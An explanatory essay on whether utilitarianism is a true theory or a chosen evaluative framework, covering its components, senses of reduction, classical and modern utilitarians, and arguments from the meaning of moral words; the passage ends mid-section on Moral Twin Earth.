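# Utilitarianism as a Chosen Framework for Evaluation, and What Its Reductionism Shows

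## Utilitarianism, its parts, and three things called reduction

Utilitarianism is the view that one should judge acts by the total well-being in their consequences, regardless of who gains and who loses. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed its classical form in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Utilitarianism's best-known rival is deontology, the view that acts are right or wrong according to rules and duties, such as the duty not to lie.

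Philosophers disagree about whether utilitarianism states a fact about the world, as a theory in physics does, or is a standard that people can adopt or decline. Utilitarians start from one kind of value, located in individual lives, and reach every other moral verdict by adding it up. Physicists also explain large things in terms of small ones, and some people take the success of that method as a sign that physics describes the world correctly. A related question is whether this resemblance gives any reason to think utilitarianism is true.

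Both questions came up in a short exchange between two bloggers in January 2015. In *utilitarianism to deontology*, a post on the blog Skeptic's Play, trivialknot (2015) called physics and utilitarianism reductionist in the same sense. Given the basic laws and the initial state of the universe, a powerful enough simulation could predict everything that happens, and temperature is a convenient summary of part of the result. Likewise, someone who could work out every world that might follow from each available act could say exactly which acts are right, and rights and obligations would be convenient summaries. For instance, a person dropping bricks off a roof cannot tell which brick will hit somebody, so a calculation that allows for this uncertainty leads to a rule against dropping bricks.

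According to trivialknot, the similarity ends there. The universe runs on its basic laws, but nobody can say that it runs on utilitarianism. People have moral intuitions that came from evolution, society or chance, and they build theories to fit them. Precision also matters differently in the two cases. Suppose someone learns for certain that dropping a particular brick will hurt no one and will kill a butterfly that would otherwise have set off a hurricane a century later. That extra precision changes dropping the brick from unacceptable to acceptable.

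The Barefoot Bum (2015), in *Utilitarianism and physics*, replied as a supporter of utilitarianism. He agreed that it is a framework people may choose for evaluating their actions, not a description of how the world is. He thought its reductionism makes it easier to use but is no reason to call it true, and he would not call it true in any case. He also thought reductionism very useful in physics, but found its connection with truth hard to justify there. He saw little contrast in precision between utilitarianism and physics, since physics has chaos theory and the three-body problem, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. In a follow-up post, *The Barefoot Bum comments on utilitarianism*, trivialknot (2015) quoted the reply and agreed. Nobody in the exchange defended the opposite view, and the two bloggers stated their position on reductionism and truth more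 than they argued for it.

### The three components

In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams (1982) described utilitarianism as a combination of consequentialism, welfarism and sum-ranking. Consequentialism is the view that one should judge acts only by how good the resulting states of affairs are. Welfarism is the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it. Sum-ranking means ranking states of affairs by adding up individual well-being.

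An example illustrates each of them. Ana has promised to spend Saturday helping Ben move house. On Friday night their friend Cleo breaks her wrist and asks Ana to spend the day with her instead. Suppose one can measure how well the day goes for each person, and that the numbers include any later effects, such as Ben trusting Ana less.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
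| Ana keeps her promise to Ben | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Ana goes to Cleo | 4 | 2 | 9 | 15 | 2 |

The numbers could stand for pleasure minus pain, which was Bentham's view of well-being, or for the fulfilment of desires, which was the view of the twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare. Either way the procedure is the same. Welfarism strips each outcome down to a list of three numbers, (4, 5, 4) or (4, 2, 9). Sum-ranking then turns each list into a single total:

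W = u(Ana) + u(Ben) + u(Cleo)

The totals are 13 and 15. Who had which number no longer matters, since (9, 4, 2) would also total 15. The outcome with 15 is better, and consequentialism ranks acts by their outcomes, so going to Cleo is the better act. The promise counts only through its effects on the three numbers.

One can drop any one component and keep the other two, and in this case each change reverses the verdict. Someone who rejects consequentialism may agree that 15 is the better outcome and still think that Ana must keep her promise. Someone who rejects welfarism may judge acts by outcomes but count a broken promise as bad in itself and subtract, say, three points for it. Going to Cleo then scores 12, and keeping the promise scores 13. Someone who rejects sum-ranking may consider only well-being but rank outcomes by how the worst-off person fares, in which case keeping the promise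 wins by 4 to 2. Sen and Williams mention this last rule as a form of welfarist consequentialism that economists commonly use. It derives from John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off.

The example uses the direct form of the theory, in which one chooses between acts by comparing their totals. In indirect forms, one uses the totals to choose rules or dispositions, then judges acts by those. An indirect utilitarian might tell Ana to keep her promise because a habit of keeping promises produces more well-being than a habit of recalculating each time.

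### The descriptive and framework readings

Comparing 15 with 13 is arithmetic, but philosophers dispute whether the larger total makes going to Cleo the right thing to do.

On the descriptive reading of utilitarianism, that step is true or false whatever anyone's attitude to it, so everyone could be mistaken in accepting or rejecting it. On the framework reading, it is a standard of evaluation that people adopt or decline, not a report of facts. Decathlon scoring is a rough parallel. Officials use a table to convert times and distances into points, then add the points. Once they have adopted the table, who won is a matter of fact, but nobody thinks the table itself reports a fact about running and jumping.

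The Barefoot Bum stated the framework reading, although his own account of utilitarianism does not fit it perfectly. He began with four principles that he called more or less scientific. A separate "ethical ideology" contained the instruction to maximise happiness and the rule that nobody's happiness has special importance. Most of the four principles are claims about psychology, such as that people pursue goals. But they include the claim that happiness is intrinsically good, which looks like a moral claim stated as a fact.

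Normative ethics is the study of which acts are right, while metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) sorts the main metaethical positions by whether they hold that moral claims purport to report facts, and whether they hold that any of those claims are true. Moral realists answer yes to both questions. In the traditional, stronger sense of the term, they also hold that the facts do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them. Non-cognitivists answer no to the first question, because they think moral sentences mainly express attitudes or prescriptions. A. J. Ayer, for example, thought that calling theft wrong was like mentioning theft in a tone of disapproval. Error theorists think that moral claims do purport to report facts but that none of them is true, which is how an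 atheist views claims about what God wants.

Non-objectivism is a position between realism and error theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates it with a diamond. It is a fact that the diamond is made of carbon and a fact that its price is $1,000, but only the price depends on people's opinions. Non-objectivists think moral facts are like the price.

Philosophers tend to favour cognitivism, the view that moral judgments can be true or false. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, about 69% of 1,636 respondents accepted or leaned towards cognitivism and 21% towards non-cognitivism. Error theorists are also cognitivists, so the 69% may include people who are not moral realists.

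Each reading is compatible with more than one of these positions. A realist who is a utilitarian takes the descriptive reading and thinks the theory is true, but an error theorist can take the same reading and think the theory fails along with all its rivals. The framework reading fits well with non-cognitivism, but an error theorist who has given up on moral truth and still wants a standard to live by can also adopt it.

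Views about which acts are right can therefore vary largely independently of views about what moral claims are. Two people may agree that Ana should go to Cleo even if one thinks this is a fact and the other thinks it expresses an attitude, and two realists may disagree about what Ana should do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* lists George Berkeley, Mill, G. E. Moore and Hare as philosophers who all accepted some form of utilitarianism but held radically different metaethical views. The entry also reports the philosopher Stephen Darwall's observation that metaethical naturalists, who think that moral facts fit within the scientific picture of the world, have nearly always been utilitarians, though many utilitarians have not been naturalists.

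*Normative Ethics and Metaethics* (Schroeder 2015) sets out the limits of this independence. Traditional non-cognitivism is neutral about which acts are right or wrong. The statement that people use "wrong" to condemn things implies nothing about whether Ana would act wrongly. But suppose a philosopher says that to be wrong just is to fail to maximise happiness. If the numbers in the table measure happiness, this view implies that Ana acts wrongly by helping Ben move. A complete theory of that kind belongs to both metaethics and normative ethics.

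### Three senses of reduction

When people call utilitarianism reductionist they may have any of three things in mind.

One is reduction to one scale, which treats all interests, ideals and desires as amounts of a single quantity. Sen and Williams use the word "reduction" for this, and describe it as representing them all as preferences that differ in intensity. Ben's fall from 5 to 2 involves both an interest, because he needs help with his furniture, and an ideal, because he believes that friends should keep their word. To arrive at 2, somebody has to treat both as preferences of a certain strength, perhaps taking off two points for the furniture and one for the ideal. Sen and Williams say that utilitarians and their critics profoundly disagree about whether this is a proper way to justify a decision.

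Property reduction concerns what moral properties are. Heathwood (2013), in *Reductionism in Ethics*, defines reductionists as those who hold that moral properties are identical to properties one can express in non-moral vocabulary. For example, goodness might simply be pleasure. Some reductionists think such an identity is true by definition, as it is that a triangle is a three-sided figure. Others think it has to be discovered, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Identities that have to be discovered can be compared to bridge laws in physics, which link a term of one theory to a term of another, such as temperature to mean kinetic energy.

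Schroeder uses two versions of consequentialism to distinguish a general moral principle from a property reduction, since the two are easy to confuse. For Sidgwick, there is one basic obligation, to bring about the most good, and Ana should go to Cleo this Saturday because doing so would fulfill it. For Moore, to be right just is to bring about the most good. They give Ana the same advice, but only Moore is explaining what rightness consists in. Even he does not offer a full property reduction, because "good" is itself a moral term and he did not think it could be expressed in non-moral terms.

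The last of the three is additivity, the claim that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. Sum-ranking applies this idea to people, so the outcome in which Ana goes to Cleo is worth 4 + 2 + 9. We can also ask whether additivity holds for other wholes, such as a person's day. Cleo's 9 might be the sum of a morning worth 3 and an afternoon worth 6, or the day as a whole might be worth more than the sum of its hours.

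The example shows that these are separate commitments:

- Someone who ranks the outcomes by the worst-off person has put everyone on one scale, since she compares Ben's 2 with a 4. But she does not add, and she has said nothing about what goodness is.
- Someone may think that for an act to be wrong is just for people in general to disapprove of it, which is one of Heathwood's illustrations. That is a property reduction. To find out whether Ana acts wrongly he would ask around, and he needs neither a scale nor a sum.
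- Someone may keep two accounts, one for well-being and one for kept promises, and refuse to set any rate of exchange between them. Keeping the promise comes to (4, 0) + (5, 1) + (4, 0) = (13, 1), and going to Cleo comes to (15, 0). Each whole is exactly the sum of its parts, but there is no single quantity, and she may be unable to say which outcome is better. She too can leave open what goodness is.

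A utilitarian needs both the single scale, which Sen and Williams regard as essential to every utilitarian theory, and additivity across persons. Property reduction is optional, and it is the only one of the three that involves a metaethical commitment, because to say that goodness is pleasure is to say that there are facts about goodness. (If the reduction is to something like general disapproval, those facts depend on people's attitudes, and Heathwood calls such a theory constructivist.) One can use a single scale and add up values on it purely as a matter of policy, as the decathlon officials do.

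The reductionism that trivialknot described, calculating verdicts from the outcomes of acts, relies on the scale and the sum. It would work the same way whether or not goodness is identical to anything in the natural world.

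## What utilitarians have said their theory is

Most of the leading utilitarians agreed that nobody can prove their basic principle in the ordinary way. Some thought people can see that it is true without a proof, while others thought it expresses an attitude or a commitment.

### Bentham and Mill

Bentham wrote in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that no one could give a direct proof of the principle of utility, because he used it to prove everything else and a chain of proofs has to start somewhere. He added that such a proof was also needless.

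Bentham offered a series of challenges instead of a proof. He asked anyone who rejects the principle what they would judge by instead, and whether it is anything more than their own sentiment. If it is only sentiment, and they hold that it binds other people, they are despots. If everyone's sentiment is a standard for that person alone, there are as many standards as people, and two people who disagree have nothing more to say to each other. At most, these challenges show that the principle settles disputes better than its rivals, which is a practical reason to adopt it but does not show that it is true.

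Bentham also thought that "ought", "right" and "wrong" have meaning only when people apply them according to the principle of utility. Taken literally, this means that someone who says Ana ought to keep her promise, while admitting that going to Cleo would produce more happiness, is talking nonsense. This view is closer to a property reduction than to the framework reading. Bentham also got additivity from a definition. He called the community a fictitious body and defined its interest as the sum of its members' interests, so he did not need to argue for adding them up.

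Both sides can quote Bentham, because he sounded quite different in a later text on constitutional law. He asked what he was expressing when he said that the greatest happiness of the whole community ought to be the end of law, and answered that it was "my wish, my desire" for people to treat it as the end. This passage strongly supports the framework reading, although a person can wish for something and also believe that it is objectively right.

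Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), agreed that questions about ultimate ends do not admit of proof in the ordinary sense, but he thought there could be evidence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. In the same way, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
2. Each person desires his own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person.
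3. The general happiness is therefore a good to the aggregate of all persons.
4. People desire nothing except happiness, the parts of happiness and the means to it. Happiness is therefore the only thing desirable as an end, and promoting it is the test of all conduct.

Critics have very commonly accused Mill of deducing a value judgment from a purely factual statement in step 1, as Atkinson's *J. S. Mill's “Proof” Of The Principle Of Utility* (online 2009) reports. "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" has to mean worth desiring. Many people desire revenge, and it is still an open question whether revenge is worth having. In Mill's defence, he wrote "evidence", and he had just denied that a proof was available. He also remarked that if nobody ever treated happiness as an end, nothing could convince anyone that it was one. This more modest claim is easier to accept, but it would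 equally support anything else that people desire for its own sake, which is why Mill needed step 4.

Step 3 has a different problem. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each desire only their own happiness. Ben wants Ana to keep her promise, because he gets 5 units of happiness if she does and 2 otherwise. Cleo wants Ana to come to her instead, because she then gets 9 rather than 4. Ana gets 4 either way, so she does not mind. Going to Cleo gives the larger total, 15, but none of the three desires that total. Sidgwick made the general point in *Methods of Ethics* (1874) that when each person desires a different part of the general happiness, it does not follow that anyone desires the whole.

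Mill regarded step 4 as a question of fact, to be answered by observing oneself and other people. The obvious counterexamples were virtue and money, which some people want for their own sake. Mill replied that such people first wanted money for what it buys, and that having it later became part of their happiness. But he also described desiring a thing and finding it pleasant as two names for one psychological fact. If that is right, it is hard to see what observation could count against him. Sidgwick thought Mill was wrong, since people desire other things besides pleasure.

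### Sidgwick's axioms

Sidgwick agreed with Bentham that a first principle cannot be proved. He held that if a principle's certainty depends on the premises it is inferred from, those premises are the real first principles. So he looked for propositions that anyone could see to be true by reflecting on them carefully.

Sidgwick found only a few self-evident principles. One is that a person should not prefer a smaller present good to a greater future good if both are equally certain. Another is that the good of any one individual matters no more than the good of any other, "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". A third is that a rational being should aim at good generally, not just at some part of it. From the last two, he deduced that each of us must give another person's good as much weight as our own, except where it is smaller or less certain. He found these principles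 as self-evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equal wholes.

He did not find it self-evident that he ought to keep his promises. He thought this might be true, but that it needed some justification. So in the example, Ana's duty to Ben needs support from some other principle, while the importance of Cleo's larger gain does not.

This is the plainest form of the descriptive reading, since the axioms are supposed to be true however anyone feels about other people. But the axioms alone are not utilitarianism, because they do not mention pleasure, and Sidgwick needed a separate argument to identify universal good with universal happiness. He also described a person's good as a mathematical whole made up of the goods of different moments, and universal good as a whole made up of the goods of individuals. Much of the additivity is already in that description, before the axioms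 are applied.

Sidgwick acknowledged that his argument could convince only some egoists. If an egoist says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, one can reply that someone else's equal happiness must be just as good. But if he says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, no argument will lead him to utilitarianism. One can only point out that following utilitarian rules may be to his advantage. In his concluding chapter, Sidgwick conceded that people call this reasoning a proof only "by a stretch of language".

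Sidgwick had a different argument for people who accept ordinary moral rules. Those rules conflict, and they have exceptions that nobody can state precisely without appealing to some further principle. He argued that utilitarianism supports most of the rules, decides between them when they conflict, and combines them into a single system. He thought that if he could show this, the proof would be as complete as anyone could make it.

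This argument comes closer than any other in these texts to treating unification as a reason to believe the theory. It works only on people who already trust the rules, because their trust gives them some reason to trust a principle that organises those rules. Someone who thinks the rules are only customs would learn just that utilitarianism organises customs neatly.

### Smart, Hare and Harsanyi

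A century later, in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams 1973), the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart took over Sidgwick's system but rejected the idea that people know its principles by intellectual intuition. He praised Sidgwick's book as the best sustained exposition of act-utilitarianism, the direct form of the theory. But Smart assumed that some form of non-cognitivism was correct, so he treated the axioms as "the expressions of our ultimate attitudes or feelings". The conclusions followed from them in much the same way as before.

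The attitude Smart had in mind was generalized benevolence, a disposition to seek happiness for all mankind or perhaps for all sentient beings. He thought any group worth discussing ethics with would have some of it. He gave up on proving utilitarianism and tried to make it attractive to such people, partly by clearing up confusions that led them to keep other principles. He expected some clear-headed people to reject it anyway, and he did not regard this as an objection.

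The philosopher Charles Landesman questioned whether a non-cognitivist could talk about the logical consequences of a moral principle. Smart answered that attitudes can be consistent or inconsistent with one another. For example, someone who boos all reptiles can consistently boo snakes too, but someone who cheers for all reptiles cannot. He admitted that sentences such as "If it rains Smith's action is right" were harder to handle, but he assumed that somebody could work out an adequate theory.

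Hare also denied that moral judgments describe facts, but he thought logic constrained them far more tightly than Smart believed. He set out his argument in a paper in the collection edited by Sen and Williams. Moral judgments, in the uses that interested him, are prescriptive, so someone who sincerely says that Ana ought to go to Cleo is prescribing that she go. They are also universalisable, which means that the speaker must prescribe the same thing for every situation exactly like this one, whichever role he would occupy in it.

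Suppose Ana is making the judgment. She has to imagine being in Ben's position with Ben's desires, then in Cleo's position with Cleo's, and include her own position too. Any ideals she has about friendship count as the desires of one affected person, and her being the one who decides gives them no extra weight. Hare argued that if she gives equal weight to equal interests, she will prescribe whatever does most for the interests of all three taken together. If the numbers in the table measure the fulfilment of desires, she should go to Cleo.

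Hare's position doesn't fit neatly under either reading. He holds that moral judgments report no facts, so the descriptive reading is wrong. The framework reading would let people pick another standard, but Hare holds that those who use moral words and think clearly can avoid utilitarianism only by giving up moral language, or at least the uses of it that he was analysing.

Hare accepted that if a Nazi's desire to have no Jews around were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, utilitarianism would require people to satisfy it. He thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong. He argued that ordinary moral intuitions were not designed for cases that nobody is likely to meet, so critics should not use them to refute the theory.

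The economist John Harsanyi, writing in the same collection, derived a form of utilitarianism from axioms about rational choice and people's preferences. He regarded ethics as a branch of the general theory of rational behaviour, alongside decision theory and game theory. He distrusted moral intuitions, observing that most people raised in slave-holding societies had a clear intuition that their society's practices were morally justified.

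Harsanyi denied that reason requires everyone to be a utilitarian. Immanuel Kant had thought that anyone who listened to reason must obey the commands of morality. Harsanyi replied that "all we can prove are hypothetical imperatives". For instance, one can prove that anyone who wants the approval of an impartial and sympathetic observer should act in certain ways, but rational argument cannot make anyone want that approval. He did not consider this a setback, because in practice people can discuss moral questions rationally only if they already share some basic commitments.

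Harsanyi therefore comes very close to the framework reading, even though his argument is the most mathematical of all. Once people have made the commitment, they can prove what follows from it, just as decathlon officials can work out who won once they have a scoring table. He did add that a truth lies behind social morality, that other people are as real as we are, but an egoist can accept this and still not care about them.

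### Singer's change of view

Peter Singer, perhaps the best-known living utilitarian, has held both kinds of view. Hare supervised him at Oxford, and for many years Singer shared his universal prescriptivism. He explained why he gave it up in an interview with the Institute of Art and Ideas, *Mapping morality* (2022). On Hare's account, reason has a role in moral judgment only because of the logic of moral concepts. An amoralist, who does not use moral language, then seems to have no reason apart from self-interest not to punch a stranger in the face for nothing. Singer tried for years to avoid this conclusion within Hare's framework and eventually decided he could not.

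Around the same time, Singer read a draft of *On What Matters* by Derek Parfit, a philosopher who argued that some reasons for action do not depend on what anyone wants. The draft persuaded Singer that objectivism was a viable alternative. By objectivism he means the view that moral judgments can be true or false, and that all rational beings would in principle agree about them. He had already moved part of the way in his 2005 paper *Ethics and Intuitions*, where he suggested that the judgment that five deaths are a greater tragedy than one may be a rational intuition, something like Sidgwick's axioms. He contrasted this judgment with people's intuitions about whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to save five others.

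The change was gradual, and Singer remained a utilitarian throughout. Camosy (2012), in *Singer's shift?*, quotes Singer in 2011 as "more ready to entertain – although not yet embrace" the idea of objective ethical truths. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek then published *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), which takes its title from Sidgwick and defends much of his position.

His reason for changing deserves some caution. Unlike Hare's view, objectivism implies that the amoralist has a reason not to punch the stranger, whether or not he recognises it. But it does not provide an argument that the amoralist would accept. Sidgwick, who was an objectivist, had admitted that he could not argue the strict egoist out of egoism.

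### The 2020 survey

Philosophers in general are more inclined to moral realism than to consequentialism. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world, though not everyone answered every question. According to PhilPeople, the results on these two questions were:

| Question and number answering | Accept or lean towards |
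|---|---|
| Moral realism or anti-realism (1,719) | Realism 62%, anti-realism 26% |
| Normative ethics (1,741) | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |

Respondents could endorse more than one answer. If we count only those who chose a single theory of normative ethics, consequentialism falls to 21%, deontology to 20% and virtue ethics to 25%. The survey asked about consequentialism, not utilitarianism, so the share of utilitarians is presumably lower than 31%.

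We can't tell from these percentages whether the two views go together. About 530 respondents favoured consequentialism and about 1,070 favoured realism. Anywhere from none to all of the consequentialists could have been realists. Testing for a correlation would require comparing each respondent's answers to the two questions.

### Whether the status makes a difference

Sidgwick and Smart are the best evidence that two people can rank acts the same way and hold opposite views of the ranking's status. Both judged acts directly by their consequences, and Smart said he was trying to present Sidgwick in modern dress.

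The other comparisons are less clean. Bentham counted pleasures and Hare counted desires. Harsanyi wanted people to follow the rules that would produce the highest average utility if everyone followed them, so he would sometimes disagree with Smart about a particular act. Singer's case is imperfect too, because he also changed his view of well-being from the satisfaction of preferences to pleasure. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö was already a realist and a hedonist when Singer was neither. *Peter Singer comes out as a moral realist and hedonist* (Leiter Reports, 2022) quotes Tännsjö as saying that the two had nevertheless held similar views on many topics.

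So we cannot work out the status of utilitarianism from its verdicts or its reductionism. Sidgwick and Smart both reached their verdicts by comparing total consequences, but they disagreed about whether the principle was a truth or an attitude. Anyone who thinks the method's simplicity is a sign of truth needs a further argument.

A moral theory's status does make a difference to whether people accept it. One of Smart's main arguments against deontology was that a deontologist will sometimes obey a rule rather than prevent avoidable misery, which looks heartless. He also thought that a duty to keep promises depended too much on social convention to be an ultimate principle. Smart acknowledged that he could make this kind of appeal only because he had assumed non-cognitivism or something like it. W. D. Ross, a deontologist who believed that people can see basic duties to be true, could reply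 that promises bind us whether we like it or not.

Even on his own assumptions, Smart found it harder to argue against a theory that adds principles of justice and fair distribution to the utilitarian principle, because a benevolent person may well care about fairness too.

A person's view of what moral principles are can also affect whether she becomes a utilitarian. Sidgwick demoted the duty to keep promises because he did not find it self-evident. A lack of self-evidence is a serious defect in a principle if people are supposed to know basic moral truths by reflection, but not if basic principles express attitudes. In that case, Ana could simply be someone who cares about keeping her word.

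This testimony cannot settle who is right. Sidgwick and Smart both understood utilitarianism extremely well, and at least one of them was wrong about its status. Knowing how to apply a theory does not seem to give a person special insight into whether it states facts. Similarly, mathematicians who agree on a proof can disagree about whether numbers exist, and their skill at mathematics would not settle that question. Singer's testimony is more useful than most because he gave his reasons for changing his mind, but we still have to assess those reasons.

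The majority for moral realism is perhaps weak evidence that moral facts exist, if philosophers are reliable on such questions. It gives much less support to utilitarianism, because at least half of the realists in the survey did not endorse consequentialism, and a deontologist who believes in moral facts thinks utilitarianism gets them wrong.

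## Arguments from the meaning of moral words

If "good" meant "pleasant", then "pleasure is good" would be true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", and anyone who denied it would be misusing the word. Bentham came close to this view in his remarks about "ought" and "right". Many later philosophers concluded that he was wrong about what the words mean, but they drew very different lessons from his mistake.

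### From "is" to "ought"

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume remarked that every moral system he had met slid from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, and that no author explained the change. Ana's choice between Ben and Cleo can illustrate the gap:

1. Total well-being will be 15 if Ana goes to Cleo and 13 if she keeps her promise to Ben.
2. Therefore Ana ought to go to Cleo.

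Someone can accept the first line and deny the second without making a mistake in logic or arithmetic. The argument needs another premise, that people ought to do whatever produces the largest total. But that premise is the utilitarian principle, and it already contains an "ought". Anyone who tries to derive it from other facts, such as what people desire, will again need a premise that contains an "ought".

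Hume argued that however closely we examine a deliberate murder, we find only passions, motives, intentions and thoughts. He thought we find its wrongness only when we notice our own disapproval. Likewise, someone could measure everything that happens to Ana, Ben and Cleo on Saturday and find no "ought" among the measurements.

A deontologist who argues that Ana ought to help Ben because she promised to has also left out a premise. Either the utilitarian or the deontologist could close the gap with a definition. If "Ana ought to do it" meant "it would produce the most well-being", line 2 would restate line 1.

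### The open question argument

G. E. Moore argued that no definition of this kind could be right for the word "good". He did so in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Applied to the definition "good means pleasant", and set out in steps as Verbeek does in *Moore's Open Question Argument*, his reasoning is roughly this:

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as "pleasant".
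2. Then "This is pleasant, but is it good?" asks the same thing as "This is pleasant, but is it pleasant?"
3. The second question is closed. Anyone who seriously asks it has failed to understand the words.
4. The first question is open. For instance, a man who enjoys watching his rival fail can wonder whether his pleasure is a good thing, and he is not confused about what "good" means.
5. So the two questions differ in meaning, and "good" does not mean "pleasant".

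Moore thought the same test would defeat every other definition, including more complicated ones such as "what we desire to desire". He concluded that "good" stands for something simple and indefinable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that Sidgwick had already used the argument against Bentham, but only in passing.

The argument challenges a definition, so it leaves open whether pleasure is in fact good, or even the only good thing. Moore warned against assuming that whatever is universally true must be true by definition. A hedonist can therefore accept all five steps and say he was making a substantive claim all along. The argument also raises a problem for Moore's own view, in the same book, that "right" means "productive of the most good". Ana might ask herself on Friday night, "This would do the most good, but is it right?", and that question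 seems just as open.

One objection is that the argument would refute definitions too easily. Heathwood illustrates this with the word "knows", which many philosophers once defined as having a justified true belief. It always seemed reasonable to ask whether someone with a justified true belief really had knowledge, but that did not refute the definition. Philosophers gave it up when they found cases of justified true belief that clearly were not knowledge. If a correct definition can be far from obvious, a question can seem open when it isn't.

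The forum post *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* reports a related reply, that what people intuitively mean by "good" corresponds to an enormously complicated function that nobody can yet write down, and that this is why every simple definition leaves a question open. The reply may preserve the idea that "good" has a definition, but it doesn't help a classical utilitarian, because it rules out simple definitions such as "pleasant".

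Hare's version of the argument starts from people's use of "good" to commend things, rather than from how a question feels. If "good" meant "something we desire", then "this thing we desire is good" would mean only that we desire what we desire, and nobody could use it to commend anything. This version relies on a view about what moral words are for, and a realist may reply that people can commend a thing by describing it.

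### Ayer's exception and Brandt's proposal

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer argued that defining "right" as something like "would cause the greatest happiness" gets the word's meaning wrong, because we can deny the definition without contradicting ourselves. Ben can say that going to Cleo would cause the greatest happiness and that it would still be wrong. He may be mistaken, but he has not contradicted himself, as he would if he called somebody a married bachelor. Ayer used the same argument against people who define "right" as "generally approved of".

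Ayer then made an exception that is important for the framework reading. He said he rejected utilitarianism only as an analysis of our existing moral notions, not as a proposal "to replace our existing ethical notions by new ones". He allowed that people could invent a language in which every moral term has a non-moral definition, and that adopting it might even be desirable. The open question argument has no force against such a proposal, because someone who suggests a new use for a word is not describing its existing use.

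The American philosopher Richard Brandt, himself a utilitarian, thought moral philosophers should be making proposals of this sort. Brandt (1963), in *Moral Philosophy and The Analysis of Language*, gave several reasons why ordinary usage cannot settle moral questions:

- Most people have no definite meaning in mind when they say "good" or "obligatory", and are puzzled if someone asks them for one.
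- We might try to work out a person's implicit meaning from the principles he accepts. But then we cannot use that meaning to correct his principles. If a man's principles are not utilitarian, we have no grounds for saying that "right" in his mouth means "maximises the good".
- Meanings probably differ between speakers. A devout person who searches Scripture to find out her duty may have a different concept of duty from Bertrand Russell's.
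- English often runs separate questions together. "Wrong" can mean that sound principles forbid an act, or that the person who did it deserves blame.

The second reason especially undermines attempts to convert people to utilitarianism by appealing to what their own words mean. It applies to Hare as well as to Bentham.

Brandt thought a philosopher should be satisfied with a set of moral concepts if it lets him raise all the questions he considers important, and if the method it implies for answering them is all that he thinks possible or necessary. He compared this to the way philosophers of science decide how to use "cause" or "explanation", partly by reviewing the advantages of each use. He added that if people get used to the new concepts and still want to ask the old questions, something is wrong with the new concepts. Moore's question can therefore still be used to test whether a proposed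 set of concepts is adequate, though it no longer tests whether a definition is accurate.

Brandt later made his own detailed proposal in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), using what he called reforming definitions. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt suggested replacing "good" with "rationally desired". A desire is rational in this sense if the person would still have it after repeatedly and vividly confronting the relevant facts. Brandt claimed that people could use the new phrase to make every identifiable point they now make with "good", and some further points.

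Sennett objected that an alcoholic's craving might survive any amount of vivid information, and Brandt would then have to call it rational. Brandt accepted that some deeply ingrained desires would count as rational. But many people would still want to ask whether satisfying such a craving is good for the alcoholic, and by Brandt's own test, their wanting to ask is a reason to revise the definition. Sennett also distrusted the phrase "identifiable point", because if it covers only what people can say in non-moral language, Brandt's claim that nothing is lost becomes trivial.

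A utilitarian can make a simpler proposal, that we use "right" to mean "produces the most well-being". Once people adopt it, "Ana's going to Cleo is right" states an ordinary fact about total well-being. But a deontologist could likewise propose that "right" mean "in accordance with one's promises and other duties". Each would then say true things in his own vocabulary, but neither would gain evidence for his theory, and they would still have to decide which definition should guide their actions.

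### Water and H₂O

Realists have a different reply to Moore. As Horgan and Timmons (1996) explain in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, scientists have established many identities that are not true by definition. Water is H₂O, but "water" does not mean "H₂O", and a competent speaker in 1700 could have wondered what water was made of. An open question shows only that two words differ in meaning, and such words can still stand for the same thing, so goodness might be pleasure even though "good" does not mean "pleasant".

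This is a good reply to Moore, but it establishes only a possibility. A realist still needs to explain how the word "good" came to refer to one property and not another. According to the philosopher Richard Boyd's causal account, a term refers to whatever property regulates its use, meaning that causal connections between people and the property tend, over time, to make what they say with the term approximately true of it. People have long recognised H₂O, drunk it and corrected each other about it, so "water" refers to H₂O. If happiness has regulated people's use of "good" in the same way, "good" refers to happiness, whatever anyone thinks it means.

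Horgan and Timmons attacked this account with a thought experiment they call Moral Twin Earth. They modelled it on a story by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about a planet like ours whose lakes contain a different liquid, XYZ, which people there call "water". Most philosophers who consider Putnam's story agree that "water" there refers to XYZ. A visitor from Earth who said "Water is H₂O" would not be disagreeing with a local who said "Water is XYZ".

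In the moral version, people on both planets use "right" and "wrong" to decide what to do and to praise and blame each other. On Earth, a property described by a consequentialist theory regulates their use of these words, while on Moral Twin Earth the regulating property is described by a deontological theory. Suppose an Earthling says it would be right for Ana to go to Cleo, and a Twin Earthling says it would be wrong. On Boyd's account, they are talking about different properties, so both statements can be true.

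That seems mistaken. Horgan and Timmons say that the two groups would surely translate each other's moral words into their own and argue about what is right. They add that an example from Earth may be enough to make the point. Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick disagreed fundamentally about whether the state may tax people to pay for welfare, and further reflection seemed unlikely to bring them to agree. If different properties regulated their moral words, Boyd's account would imply that they had never disagreed about whether welfare spending was wrong.

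Realists have several ways to answer:

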